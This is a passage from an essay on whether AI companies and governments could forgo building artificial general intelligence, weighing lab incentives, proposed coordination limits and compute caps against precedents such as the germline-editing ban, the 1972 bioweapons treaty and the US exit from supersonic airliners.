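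None of this proves he was insincere. Someone can predict an outcome without pursuing it, and specialised products may need general models. MAI-DxO, for example, works by directing general-purpose language models. A better test of sincerity is whether a laboratory gives up something it could have sold. *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Microsoft will put human control ahead of maximum capability. Outsiders could judge that promise if the company said which abilities it had left out and what they would have been worth. The same test would apply to Dario Amodei, who prefers the term "powerful AI".

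If companies gave up the goal of artificial general intelligence, they would probably still build general models but give them less autonomy. A laboratory that wanted tools would still sell a model that could discuss both law and medicine. But it would have less reason to train the model to work unsupervised for weeks, and more reason to fund proofs that people could stop it.

Competition makes this difficult for one laboratory to do alone. Suleyman admits that developers of less safe systems may move faster, and says that companies and governments will have to coordinate. Sina reports that in November 2026 OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki proposed common limits that no company would exceed until researchers could understand and monitor models more reliably. Such limits would slow the pursuit of AGI without abandoning it. For governments, Aguirre suggests an "Apollo project" for controllable AI, with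 public money for secure chips and software and for scientific research. A government that believed AGI would decide the next war might fund the secure chips and still race to build AGI.

### Technical aims that people have given up

People have given up technical aims before, such as human germline editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in a way its descendants can inherit. Many countries forbid doctors to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited twin girls as embryos to try to protect them from HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

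The ban resembles what Aguirre wants because it stops one use of a technology and permits others. Doctors can still treat patients with edited cells if the patients' children won't inherit the changes. In 2023 Britain and the United States approved a treatment for sickle-cell disease in which a patient's blood stem cells are edited in a laboratory and then returned to the patient. But germline editing was much easier to give up than AGI would be. The forbidden act is clear, most families who fear an inherited disease can screen embryos instead, and a country that edits embryos gains no quick advantage over its rivals. AGI might emerge gradually from products that people already use, and companies and governments expect to gain from having it first. Even the ban on germline editing didn't stop He, and start-ups have since raised money to study embryo editing.

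Biological weapons are closer to AGI in this respect, because states feared what their rivals would do. President Nixon ended the American offensive programme in 1969, and a treaty banning the weapons followed in 1972. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly expanded its own programme. The United States could tolerate the risk of cheating partly because it still had nuclear weapons. A country that gave up AGI might have nothing comparable if a rival cheated and AGI proved decisive.

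A country sometimes loses little by dropping out of a technology race. In 1971 the US Congress stopped funding a supersonic airliner while Britain and France went on building Concorde, which never recovered its development costs. If AGI's effects spread as slowly as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, a government might also lose little by letting others go first, but it would have to decide before it knew whether that forecast was right.

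A ban on AGI would be easier to enforce because training the largest models takes huge data centres, which are harder to hide than a biology laboratory. A large company has already accepted a ban that included a numerical limit. Microsoft's contract with OpenAI barred it from pursuing AGI by itself and capped the computing power it could use to train a model, according to Fortune (2025). But Microsoft had access to OpenAI's models while the ban lasted, and it announced its own superintelligence team within weeks of a new agreement that removed the ban. A limit on computing power would also need to be tightened regularly. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a limit that was strict enough today would be 32 times too high in five years.
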